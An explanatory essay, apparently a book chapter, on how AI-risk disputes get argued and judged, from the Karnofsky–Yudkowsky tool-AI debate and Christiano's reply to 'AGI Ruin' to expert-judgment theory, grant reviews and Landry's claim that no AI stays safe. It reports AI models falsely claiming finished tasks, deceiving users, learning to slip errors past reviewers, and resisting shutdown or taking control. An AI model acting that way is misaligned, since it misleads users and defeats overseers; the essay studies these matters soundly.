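An AI can't score every possible action, for example, because there are far too many. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show what a good planner has to do instead. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in at most 20. A tool that did better than people at such problems would seem much less like Google Maps, because it would have to do original research and write its own programs.

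He also thought the explanation in step 2 was harder than it looked. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, an honest answer would list billions of possible continuations. The tool has to select a few things to tell the user, so somebody has to define what makes one explanation better than another. A reader on LessWrong had suggested an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool truthfully tells him that he will soon die of it. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Programmers who reward accurate explanations may get answers like this, but if they reward good results instead, the tool may tell the patient something false that leads him to take the action it ranks highest.

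Yudkowsky's other main argument was that plenty of software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out wherever human advice is more trouble than it is worth, so he saw no reason to expect that advanced AI would only give advice.

The reply drew more than 350 comments. In one of them, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by describing a tool based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI only predicts what its sensors will report next. Its programmers wouldn't know which parts of its calculations represented people, atoms or anything else, so they couldn't ask it about the things they cared about. Nine years later, Christiano and colleagues made the same difficulty the centre of their work on the diamond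 vault.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has the same problem, and that the problem is manageable. He said Google Maps doesn't work out a route the way he does, but he can understand its directions. Yudkowsky replied that the program that won Netflix's contest for predicting which films people would like combined 107 algorithms, and that its individual predictions would be much harder to explain. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite comparison and treats it as decisive.

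By the end they at least knew what they still disagreed about, and Karnofsky listed the differences, such as how often developers can make complicated software understandable. He asked for examples of existing programs that developers had to prove safe before running them because they couldn't rely on trial and error. A reader suggested encryption software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that encryption can fail even after 100 experts have checked the proof, for instance because an attacker can learn the secret key by timing the computer. This supported Karnofsky's doubts about relying on proofs.

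### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. In 2012 hardly any established AI researchers had endorsed the institute's arguments. He had taken this as a sign that they knew of a strong counterargument but weren't bothering to state it, and he thought it was probably the difference between tools and agents.

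Karnofsky then got to know people in the field and found that most had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. He had also expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because it made much the same case as the institute. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and none of the researchers he saw criticising it used an argument like his. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives his full account.

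This told Karnofsky what experts thought, but it didn't show whether tools would work. He also had technical reasons for changing his mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, looked like it might produce a useful agent more easily than a useful tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He had known in 2012 that both problems were possible, but had thought them unlikely. He concluded that tools were more likely to prove infeasible than he used to think, but not that they had no potential.

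Yudkowsky's side had therefore raised the right possibilities, but the argument on LessWrong didn't persuade Karnofsky that they were likely. He says progress in AI persuaded him. He later joined Anthropic, as Wiblin notes when introducing an interview with him.

### How the tool objection looks now

In the 2023 thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, people tried to judge which side of the old argument had predicted better. The person who started it credited Karnofsky with roughly predicting chatbots, which mostly just answered questions. But the writer Gwern had argued that agents would be more capable and more valuable than tools, and companies were already turning their chatbots into agents as fast as they could. On another forum's copy of the thread, a commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool camp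 expected but was still "extremely non-agentic".

That second judgement is out of date. By 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were doing alignment research for two days at a time, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Gwern were right that people would not be content with AI that only gave advice.

Evidence also counts against Karnofsky's belief that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes reports that it has finished coding tasks that are impossible, and reporting to the user is the step he thought was safe. He could fairly reply that he meant a program whose makers write each step themselves, not a model trained on rewards. His argument may be true of hand-written programs, but nobody has found a way to write one with the abilities of today's models.

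The institute got something wrong as well. A commenter in the 2023 thread recalled an example that Nate Soares of MIRI had used six years earlier, based on the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. An AI with that goal might flood the room, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot built on a language model to fill the cauldron, stop when asked and leave the room dry. If so, giving an AI a simple, common-sense goal is much easier than the example suggested. The commenter still took the risk of deception seriously.

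People have also struggled to agree on what would count as evidence. In another thread, someone predicted that future systems would still be about as tool-like as GPT-4. A reader objected that nobody had said how to measure how tool-like a system is, and that the disagreement was almost entirely about that question.

### The replies to "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster. About two weeks later, Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, setting out 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. The agreements are substantial. Christiano accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that no current plan for alignment is particularly likely to work without many changes.

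In his first disagreement, Christiano separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky treats as one. He accepts that developers have to get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. The distinction matters because the first claim alone doesn't rule out a plan. Surgeons also have to get a patient's operation right the first time, but they can practise beforehand.

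Christiano also criticises how Yudkowsky argues against whole fields of research. Yudkowsky may show that one way of using a method fails, such as one way of training models with tools that look inside them. To show that the research won't succeed, he would have to address the strongest existing version and ask whether people could fix its faults as they learned more. Future researchers can choose the details, so a critic has to argue against all the choices they might make.

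Some of the disagreements matter a great deal to particular plans. The plan to automate alignment research, for example, depends on whether people can verify an AI's contributions. Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't, and Christiano replies that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Christiano's list of disagreements doesn't resolve the dispute. He warns that he has stated them mostly without argument, and his sentence about other fields doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' later point that an AI trained on reviewers' approval will learn to make the errors reviewers miss.

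The comments did settle one small point. Christiano had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A reader who agreed with nearly everything else on the list objected that "obsolete" would mean people had nothing left to add. Christiano admitted the claim was incorrect, and the post now marks those words as retracted. He still thought AI might contribute a lot compared with people.

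A longer exchange in the comments narrowed one of Yudkowsky's objections. He had written that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory data to make an AI care about particular things in the world, rather than about the data itself. One researcher answered that genes and upbringing somehow make people care about real things, since children still love animals after learning that animals are made of cells. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that nobody chose what people would care about, whereas an AI's developers need to choose. The researcher replied that human values are at least predictable, since parents don't worry that their child will grow up to care about door hinges.

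They ended up separating two questions: whether training can reliably give a mind values about the outside world, and whether developers can steer those values towards a target of their choice. Humans are evidence that something like the first is possible, though they are no evidence for the second. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to the second question, but a safety plan needs a good answer to both.

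The same researcher mentioned writing a list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin" and keeping it private. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If so, the forum's record was a misleading guide to what specialists believed. A participant in LessWrong's later review of Christiano's post thought that most people working on the problem had views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, and valued the post partly for showing this.

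### Eight researchers and a list of plans

In August 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight of them anonymously recorded how far they agreed with each of Yudkowsky's arguments. They said they weren't speaking for DeepMind or for all its safety researchers.

When the team set out its own plan for alignment, it summarized which of Yudkowsky's points it accepted. It agreed that an AI's abilities will probably carry over to areas its developers didn't intend, possibly further than its alignment does. It also agreed that giving an AI the right goal in training doesn't ensure that the AI adopts it. But it thought that countries and companies might cooperate to slow AI down, and that researchers could probably learn to understand what happens inside models, though with great difficulty.

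The team agreed with Yudkowsky that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, goes against the natural tendencies of a capable AI, but disagreed that the problem is unsolvable. A list of yes and no answers can mislead because anyone who counted only the first answer would think the team was more pessimistic than it was.

Eight people from one company can't speak for the whole field, and they could all be wrong. But their answers do count against the idea that only outsiders take these objections seriously. The survey was also popular, with 395 points listed in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), but the score doesn't show whether readers agreed with the eight researchers, agreed with Yudkowsky, or just liked having the answers in one place.

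In July 2022, Soares went through other researchers' plans one by one and argued that most of them miss the hard part of the problem. He expects that part to come when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas and its alignment doesn't keep up. Some of those researchers responded in the comments.

How much this objection matters depends on how sudden the change is. Christiano had already argued that current methods don't require a big jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable. If he is right, a plan can leave out Soares's hard part and still work, but if Soares is right, a plan that has worked on every earlier system may fail on the next. Neither could show he was right by pointing to a mistake in the other's reasoning, because they were predicting how future systems would develop.

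Specialists still disagree about whether AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that it will, but he finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

### Forecasting with the other side

Publishing a conversation between two people is one way to make them answer each other. Conjecture, an AI safety company, did this with a December 2022 Slack discussion between Christiano and its own Gabriel Alfour. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing each other, alignment is hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and there was little time. Only the second reason is a technical objection, so even a complete answer to it would have left him with the other two.

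In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had unusually good forecasting records. Over eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

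| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Each group could describe the other's arguments by then, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other.

The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best one about the near future was whether, before 2030, an independent testing organisation would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only a small part of the gap. A good crux must be a question that the two sides expect to turn out differently, or one whose answer would change their estimates by different amounts. If both groups expect such an AI by 2030 but only one finds it alarming,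 the test result won't bring them together.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Many of the sceptics expected AI to become dangerous slowly enough for people to respond, so part of the dispute was about timing. That helps explain why arguments about whether alignment is possible hadn't changed their minds. They could believe that every known plan had serious problems and still expect people to solve those problems in time.

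### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's record was hard to judge because he had made few predictions that anyone could check. He offered to make forecasts on any question that Yudkowsky thought would favour his own view of AI. They already had one such question.

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how smoothly AI would improve. Christiano expected fairly steady progress, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought more likely than Christiano did, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. The question was whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. They staked their credibility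 rather than money.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

The result should change an onlooker's view only moderately. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by 16 to 8, or two to one, which raises their confidence in it from 50% to about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved to 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 52%. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, Christiano more so. He had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved that year's hardest, the sixth.

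The medal also may not have been a sudden jump. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. This looks like steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected. The bettors had wanted to distinguish steady progress from a sudden jump, but a bet on a date can't easily do that when steady progress is fast.

The bet was even less relevant to whether any safety plan works. A reader of two of the bettors' earlier discussions had wondered why their disagreement mattered, since both thought that alignment was hard and that AI companies should be far more careful. An AI's winning a medal in mathematics doesn't show that its developers can make it honest. At most, the result suggests that they have less time to find out how, which is a problem for any plan that needs a lot of research first.

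People can usefully bet on intermediate results, but not on human extinction, because nobody could collect their winnings afterward. For example, Bowkis and colleagues could bet against Carlsmith on how often expert reviewers will miss errors that researchers have planted in AI-written safety papers. The bet would test a premise of a real plan, as long as both sides agreed beforehand on the kinds of error and on what the result would mean.

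### When public argument settles an objection

Public argument works best on objections that people can check. Christiano withdrew his claim about obsolete human contributions because a reader showed that "obsolete" was too strong, and three outsiders found the error in the first version of the proof about debate. People can also use public argument to work out whether an objection is as broad as it sounds. For example, once someone distinguishes "nobody can give an AI values about the world" from "nobody can choose those values", the first can't be used as evidence for the second.

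Objections that depend on how future systems will behave rarely end this way. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both argued well in 2012, but neither could know which training methods companies would use. They could only identify the facts that would decide the question. This was useful because Karnofsky recognised those facts when they appeared and changed his mind.

The lack of a reply to an objection is a poor guide to who has won the argument. Karnofsky took AI researchers' silence as a sign that they had a good answer, and later found that most had never looked at the question. A critic who gets no reply on a forum could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that there is no answer. Readers learn more when an author edits a claim, concedes a point or names a result that would change their mind.

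Sometimes a decision doesn't have to wait for the argument to end. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about one chance in 64,000 per year. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' illustrative safety case allows only one in ten million, and for a much smaller disaster. The forecast covers all AI systems together and the safety case covers one, so a particular system might still meet the limit. But its developer would have to show that it does, because accepting the sceptics' estimate would not be enough.

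## Expert referees and critics from outside the field

Public argument helps most when the person who has to decide can follow it. Suppose the director of the email company hires two mathematicians to review its plan. One tells her that a theorem rules out the company's way of checking new versions of the assistant, and the other tells her that the theorem doesn't apply. She has to decide between them by Friday but can't follow the proof.

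The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other people think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials;
- their interests and biases;
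- their track records.

The director can't check most of what the mathematicians say, but she can watch how they argue. If the first mathematician answers every point the second makes, and the second never manages to answer the first, Goldman thinks the director may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

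A later critic objected that it takes expertise to apply tests like these. This seems right about arguments, since the director may not be able to tell an answer from something that only sounds like one. It seems less true of interests, since she can find out that one of the mathematicians owns shares in a rival company without knowing any mathematics. Interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

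### When a second opinion counts

The director might ask more mathematicians and go with the majority. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why this can mislead her.

Suppose expert X accepts 80% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones. If the director starts with even odds that the objection is sound, X's acceptance moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If expert Y then accepts it too, the odds are multiplied by

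P(Y accepts | X accepts, sound) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, unsound).

If Y is as reliable as X and works independently, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, so the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If Y always copies X, the ratio is 1 / 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. They also stay at 4 to 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong. If Y follows X on 90% of sound objections but only 60% of unsound ones, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

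A minority can therefore be better evidence than a majority. If X and 20 devoted followers accept the objection, and two independent experts as good as X reject it, the odds are 4 to 1 that the two are right.

John Pollock, who developed the theory of defeaters that safety engineers use, suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent of each other until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person.

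That is a serious problem in AI safety, where the same few people keep appearing. Christiano helped invent debate, worked with Barnes to find the flaw that has been hardest to fix, developed the worst-case standard and wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky. If five researchers share his view of an obstacle, the director needs to know whether they worked it out for themselves. Personal recommendations have the same weakness when the people giving them are friends and former colleagues.

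A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to notice. Goldman's examples include researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they are competing for money. In AI safety, people who research alignment for a living have a motive to believe that it is possible, and people who campaign against AI have the opposite motive, so agreement within either group is weak evidence.

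Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see on the day whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. In AI safety, this works for predictions that can be checked soon, such as the bet on the mathematical olympiad, but not for the main question, because nobody has a record of aligning superintelligences. Goldman defines an expert, in the strong sense, as someone who has unusually many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. Nobody can tell yet who meets that definition for superintelligence.

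The director would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether the company's system meets the theorem's conditions. A logician who has never met anyone in AI safety could answer that. The director can also have her referees write down their answers before they talk to each other.

### Five papers and a grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, run jointly by staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, was deciding whether to fund MIRI. Karnofsky had criticised MIRI four years earlier while at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so they asked technical advisers and outside academics to review five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI had named as some of its best. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's main research programme, which uses mathematics to study how idealised agents should reason and includes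 the work on the Löbian obstacle.

The choice of papers favoured MIRI, so a poor verdict would be stronger evidence than a good one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought the programme had limited potential, compared with other research, to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years.

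These advisers weren't neutral. MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant that four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Christopher Olah of Google Brain, had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine learning. They were well qualified to compare MIRI's approach with the main alternative, but they had also chosen that alternative for themselves. In a field this small, Open Philanthropy might not have found anyone so qualified who hadn't made the same choice.

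The advisers' conclusion about deep learning is easier to trust because it is conditional and has a date. Ten years later, even a reader who knows no mathematics can see that deep learning produced today's most capable systems. The Löbian obstacle doesn't block current plans for such systems. This supports the advisers' doubts, but it doesn't show that Agent Foundations will be useless for whatever systems come next.

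Open Philanthropy still recommended a $500,000 grant, "despite our strong reservations". It hoped that MIRI's research might improve, credited the institute with being early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, and wanted more people to work on AI safety. None of these reasons depended on the five papers being good. Someone who saw only the grant might have concluded that experts had approved the research, though most of what they said counted against it.

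MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account before publication. In its own announcement, MIRI called the funder's early work on AI promising and described its plans to grow. A critic of MIRI complained that it usually answered doubts by saying experts would be persuaded if they gave it the time. The critic thought this was a poor reason to give more than a million dollars to an organisation that already spent about two million a year.

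The same critic had hopes for logical induction, MIRI's new way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but noticed that the people praising it on blogs were former MIRI staff or already close to the institute. In Goldman's terms, they might only have been repeating what MIRI believed. The critic then bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, on the outcome of Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice.

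MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reports that Open Philanthropy had received "a very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated this researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy (2017) explains that its first grant had been small partly because staff were unconvinced by MIRI's approach, and partly because they had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's work. The new grant was $1.25 million a year for three years.

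A favourable review by a respected outsider was better evidence than praise from MIRI's friends, but it was still one person's opinion of one result. A donor who relied on it was trusting Open Philanthropy to choose a good adviser, the adviser to recognise a good researcher, and the researcher to recognise good work. The review was also more direct evidence of the quality of MIRI's mathematics than of whether the research programme would make AI safer.

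### A claim that no AI can stay safe

Open Philanthropy asked its referees to judge mathematicians who published in the usual way. An argument is harder to judge when its author comes from outside the field and uses his own terminology. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, claims to have shown that no artificial general intelligence can stay safe for people in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers to the field, has made more than ten attempts to summarise Landry's arguments.

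Landry calls his conclusion substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is the material it is made of. As Ellen explains it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI that is fully self-sufficient, meaning that it makes its own replacement parts and no longer needs anyone's help.
2. Its parts and programs will keep changing. Those that happen to affect the world in ways that get them maintained or copied will become more common, whether or not anyone intends this.
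3. Machines need very different conditions from people. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and machines can do without oxygen.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of the machines' effects on the world to stop this process.
5. The machines will therefore change the planet until people can no longer live on it.

Landry's argument about dangerous AI is based on natural selection, whereas most others are about what the AI is trying to do. It would therefore apply even to machines whose makers gave them kind intentions. He estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

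The first premise excludes the email assistant, which can't make its own chips, and any AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs. People could avoid the danger by never building self-sufficient machines, which Ellen would welcome because he wants strict limits on AI development. But then the argument shows only that one kind of AI is unsafe, and a plan that avoids that kind can still work.

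A commenter disputed the second premise with the example of cows in India. Eating them would be useful, yet Hindus have kept them sacred for a very long time, so a culture can resist this kind of pressure. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is a short time for evolution. His reply is consistent with Landry's much shorter estimate of 500 years if time is measured in generations, because Ellen expects machines to replace their parts within days or months. At one generation a month, 500 years contains 6,000 machine generations, while 4,000 years contains only about 160 human ones.

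The same commenter's better objection was that engineers could add so many safeguards that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once. Suppose the machines replace a trillion parts a year for 500 years, and every new part contains a dangerous change. If each part has to pass ten independent checks, and each check misses 1% of dangerous changes, the chance that any part gets through in that time is about 1 in 200,000. Ellen answered that redundancy works when engineers know what to guard against, but a machine that keeps learning will change in ways its safeguards weren't built for. If all ten checks miss the same kind of change, a part with that change passes all of them. So the safeguards might fail, but the second premise doesn't show that they must.

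The third premise is plausible, though different needs don't have to conflict. Machines could use the rest of the solar system, where there is no air for them to ruin. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines would stay, and those would be the ones to worry about. This is a good answer if selection overrides whatever the machines intend, so it depends on the second and fourth premises.

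Most of the dispute is about control. Ellen argues that a control system can measure and correct only a tiny part of what a large population of machines does, while selection can act on all of it. That may be true, but a controller doesn't need to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without following a single molecule of air. Ellen calls the temperature example misleading because people also need countless other conditions that nobody could monitor completely. To complete the argument, he would have to show that some uncontrolled conditions will drift, and that the drift will be deadly before anyone notices.

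Another critic pointed out that factories are full of automated systems, yet errors don't build up and kill everyone inside, because people and machines detect and correct them. Ellen replied that factories also stay fairly safe because they depend on millions of living people to staff and supply them, whereas self-sufficient machines would have only their control systems to restrain them. That is a real difference, but Ellen didn't show that control systems would be too weak on their own.

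A reader who followed one of these exchanges thought Ellen had asserted, more than proved, that evolution would overwhelm control. The commenter who mentioned cows thought something similar about the whole argument. We can easily imagine simple worlds in which an intelligent system keeps such pressures in check, so whether one could do so in our world depends on the facts. The argument therefore shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that solving it is logically impossible. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI. He is right, but to show that the problem is unsolvable in practice he would need different evidence, such as estimates of how fast machines would change and how many harmful changes the safeguards would miss.

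### How researchers received it

Ellen himself was wary at first. He questioned Landry for three hours by phone, and some of the answers made sense to him, while others sounded like word salad. It took him months to become convinced.

Christiano spent much less time on the work. In a comment on one of Ellen's posts, he wrote that he had read it only lightly and wasn't going to engage deeply. He had concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". The essay he read claimed it is 100% possible to know that aligning AGI is 100% impossible. It compared its method to Galois theory, a branch of algebra that can show why certain equations have no general formula for their solutions. Christiano, who knows the theory, wrote that he would very much like to see a similar argument about alignment, but he found no mathematics in the essay. He thought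 its references to the halting problem were at best an allegory, and he couldn't find out what one of its central terms meant.

His one objection to the argument itself was that nobody can predict the long-term effects of having a child either, and the essay didn't explain why its reasoning applied to AI and not to children. Ellen answered that a child stops growing at adult size and needs the same conditions as everyone else, while machines could keep expanding and could need different conditions. This is a fair answer, and the essay would have been better with it.

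Ellen complained that Christiano had relied on first impressions and was keeping new ideas from the rest of the field. Ellen added that Gödel's incompleteness theorems would also have been rejected on such a quick reading. Another commenter thought Christiano was asking for more rigour than people usually ask of each other. Ellen agreed, and pointed out that Christiano had once written, without proof, that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment.

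Landry's claim needs more support than Christiano's, however, because Landry was claiming certainty, while Christiano was describing a hope that guided his research. Gödel also published a proof that other logicians could check. When Christiano asked for a link to Landry's proof, Ellen replied that the two of them hadn't just shared it because busy readers would judge it by how believable the conclusion seemed, and because even good mathematicians would struggle with Landry's formal language, which isn't mathematical notation. These difficulties call for a careful explanation of the proof, but they don't justify withholding it.

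Landry made matters worse. He wrote that he had used the phrase about 100% to provoke readers who cared more about their standing in a group than about careful reasoning. But careful readers also have good reason to stop at a claim of total certainty made without a proof, so the phrase was likely to put off the referees he needed.

The work did find some support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid $170,000 for Landry's formal reasoning, and Ellen cited this as evidence that some grant-makers were willing to take a chance on it. Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, interviewed Landry in three parts after reading his book on metaphysics. The grant and the interview suggest that intelligent people found the work worth their time, but they don't show that those people thought the argument was sound. Open Philanthropy, for example, had funded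 MIRI while doubting its whole approach.

### What each side owed the other

Goldman's test of who answers whom would mislead an onlooker here, because a person with one cause has far more time to defend it than a researcher with many other things to do. Ellen would have won on that test. He answered nearly every point at great length and complained that Christiano replied to him little or not at all.

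Christiano didn't owe Landry a full reading. Suppose 50 strangers a year send a well-known researcher a proof that alignment is impossible, and each proof takes three weeks to study. Studying them all would take 150 weeks a year. The researcher could instead spend an hour on each and study the best two properly, which would take a little over seven weeks in total. A reader who does this will sometimes reject a good argument, so he should say how much he read and why he stopped, as Christiano did. Christiano was less justified in speaking for the entire scientific community, because readers could mistake his guess for an expert verdict on an argument he hadn't studied.

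Landry and Ellen owed their readers a short list of premises in ordinary words, with the weakest one marked, and a level of confidence that matched the evidence. Landry's book is 517 pages long and gives words like "proof" and "theorem" its own meanings. No referee should have to learn a new metaphysics to find out what the argument about AI is. Ellen seems to have accepted some of this. He and Landry stopped calling the argument a proof and started calling it formal reasoning, and Ellen rewrote parts of it in terms that alignment researchers already use.

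The most useful restatement may be a mathematical model that Landry began to develop with the researcher Anders Sandberg. It starts from the cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes completely if its input changes even slightly. The model is meant for examining how much the effects of an AI's actions resemble such a function, and how thoroughly mixed deadly and harmless actions are.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible actions, numbered in order of similarity, and ten of them are deadly. If the deadly ones are numbers 501 to 510, a control system can forbid everything from 490 to 520 and lose only 31 actions. If they are scattered at random, the control system has to work out the effects of each action separately, which may be too hard for any system simpler than the AI. Landry's fourth premise now depends on which case is closer to the truth, and researchers can investigate that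 without reading any metaphysics.

A critic who had looked through some of Landry's writing expected his paper with Sandberg to be respectable but not very relevant, because its assumptions would be too strong. Ellen asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Sandberg's interest is a good reason to read the paper, but it can't make up for a bad assumption. By Ellen's own account, Sandberg had examined the part of the argument about the limits of control, so his involvement is no evidence for the premises about selection and what machines need.

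### A journal for alignment

Referees at an academic journal could have given Landry a reasoned answer, and their verdict would also have helped people who couldn't follow the argument. Goldman describes how American courts have used such verdicts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then told judges to consider several factors, including whether the work had been peer reviewed and published.

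Much alignment research has appeared only on forums or as preprints, without formal review. In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal for it, the Alignment Journal. They argue that refereeing is a public good that too few people supply, because reviewers get little in return. Existing conferences and journals serve parts of the field well but lack suitable referees for others. Forums are faster, but they don't certify quality, and readers following the latest trend can overlook good work.

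The editors plan to pay referees, credit them for their reviews, and have them write an abstract combining their views of the paper. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and to release each one when it is ready instead of in issues. They expected to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. The journal will start with theoretical and conceptual work and won't publish replications of experiments at first. Donors have paid for the first year, and an editorial board of alignment researchers is to take over decisions about scope and policy.

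Paying referees could help with work like MIRI's and Landry's, which takes a long time to read and earns volunteer reviewers little credit, but it doesn't make the field any larger. The editors thank Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, for his advice on the announcement. If someone submits a new objection to debate, many of the people best able to judge it will have worked with Irving or Christiano. The editors could add a referee from logic or theoretical computer science, who could check the proof without knowing whether it matters for AI.

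Commenters raised several other difficulties:

- One thought that most of the important questions about alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. The editors were still discussing this and asked for examples of papers they should want. Referees would face the problem that Carlsmith sees in checking conceptual research.
- Another worried about floods of worthless submissions and suggested that authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if referees rejected the paper as junk. An editor replied that *Quantum*, a physics journal, charges about $700 but waives the fee for almost anyone who asks, and still seems to get by with editors turning away bad papers.
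- A third asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making their own kind of research more prestigious. An editor thought the risk of bias was greater than the money was worth, but said the journal would consider gifts from individual employees.
- Others worried that researchers would submit only their most striking results. One remedy is to accept an experiment on the strength of its design, before anyone knows the outcome. An editor thought this mattered less for theoretical work, and pointed out that authors who dislike such a rule can publish elsewhere.

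The editors admit that the journal could become a bottleneck where people compete for status, or could waste researchers' time. They promise to publish figures on how long reviews take, how much work referees do and how satisfied authors are. Those figures would show whether the journal is fast and pleasant to deal with, but not whether its referees are right. The editors could test that by sending referees a few papers with planted errors, as researchers have proposed for AI-written work.

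They also intend to automate parts of the process. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults in the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which is some evidence that AI can help referees. An AI reviewer could do a first read of a submission like Landry's within minutes and list its undefined terms, which would save an editor time and show the author what to correct. But if authors write their papers with the same model that reviews them, the model's approval may be as little evidence of a paper's quality as praise from an expert's devoted follower.

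## External reviewers and public authorities

Journal referees can reject a paper, but their verdict doesn't bind any company. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, began reviewing arguments about models already in use.

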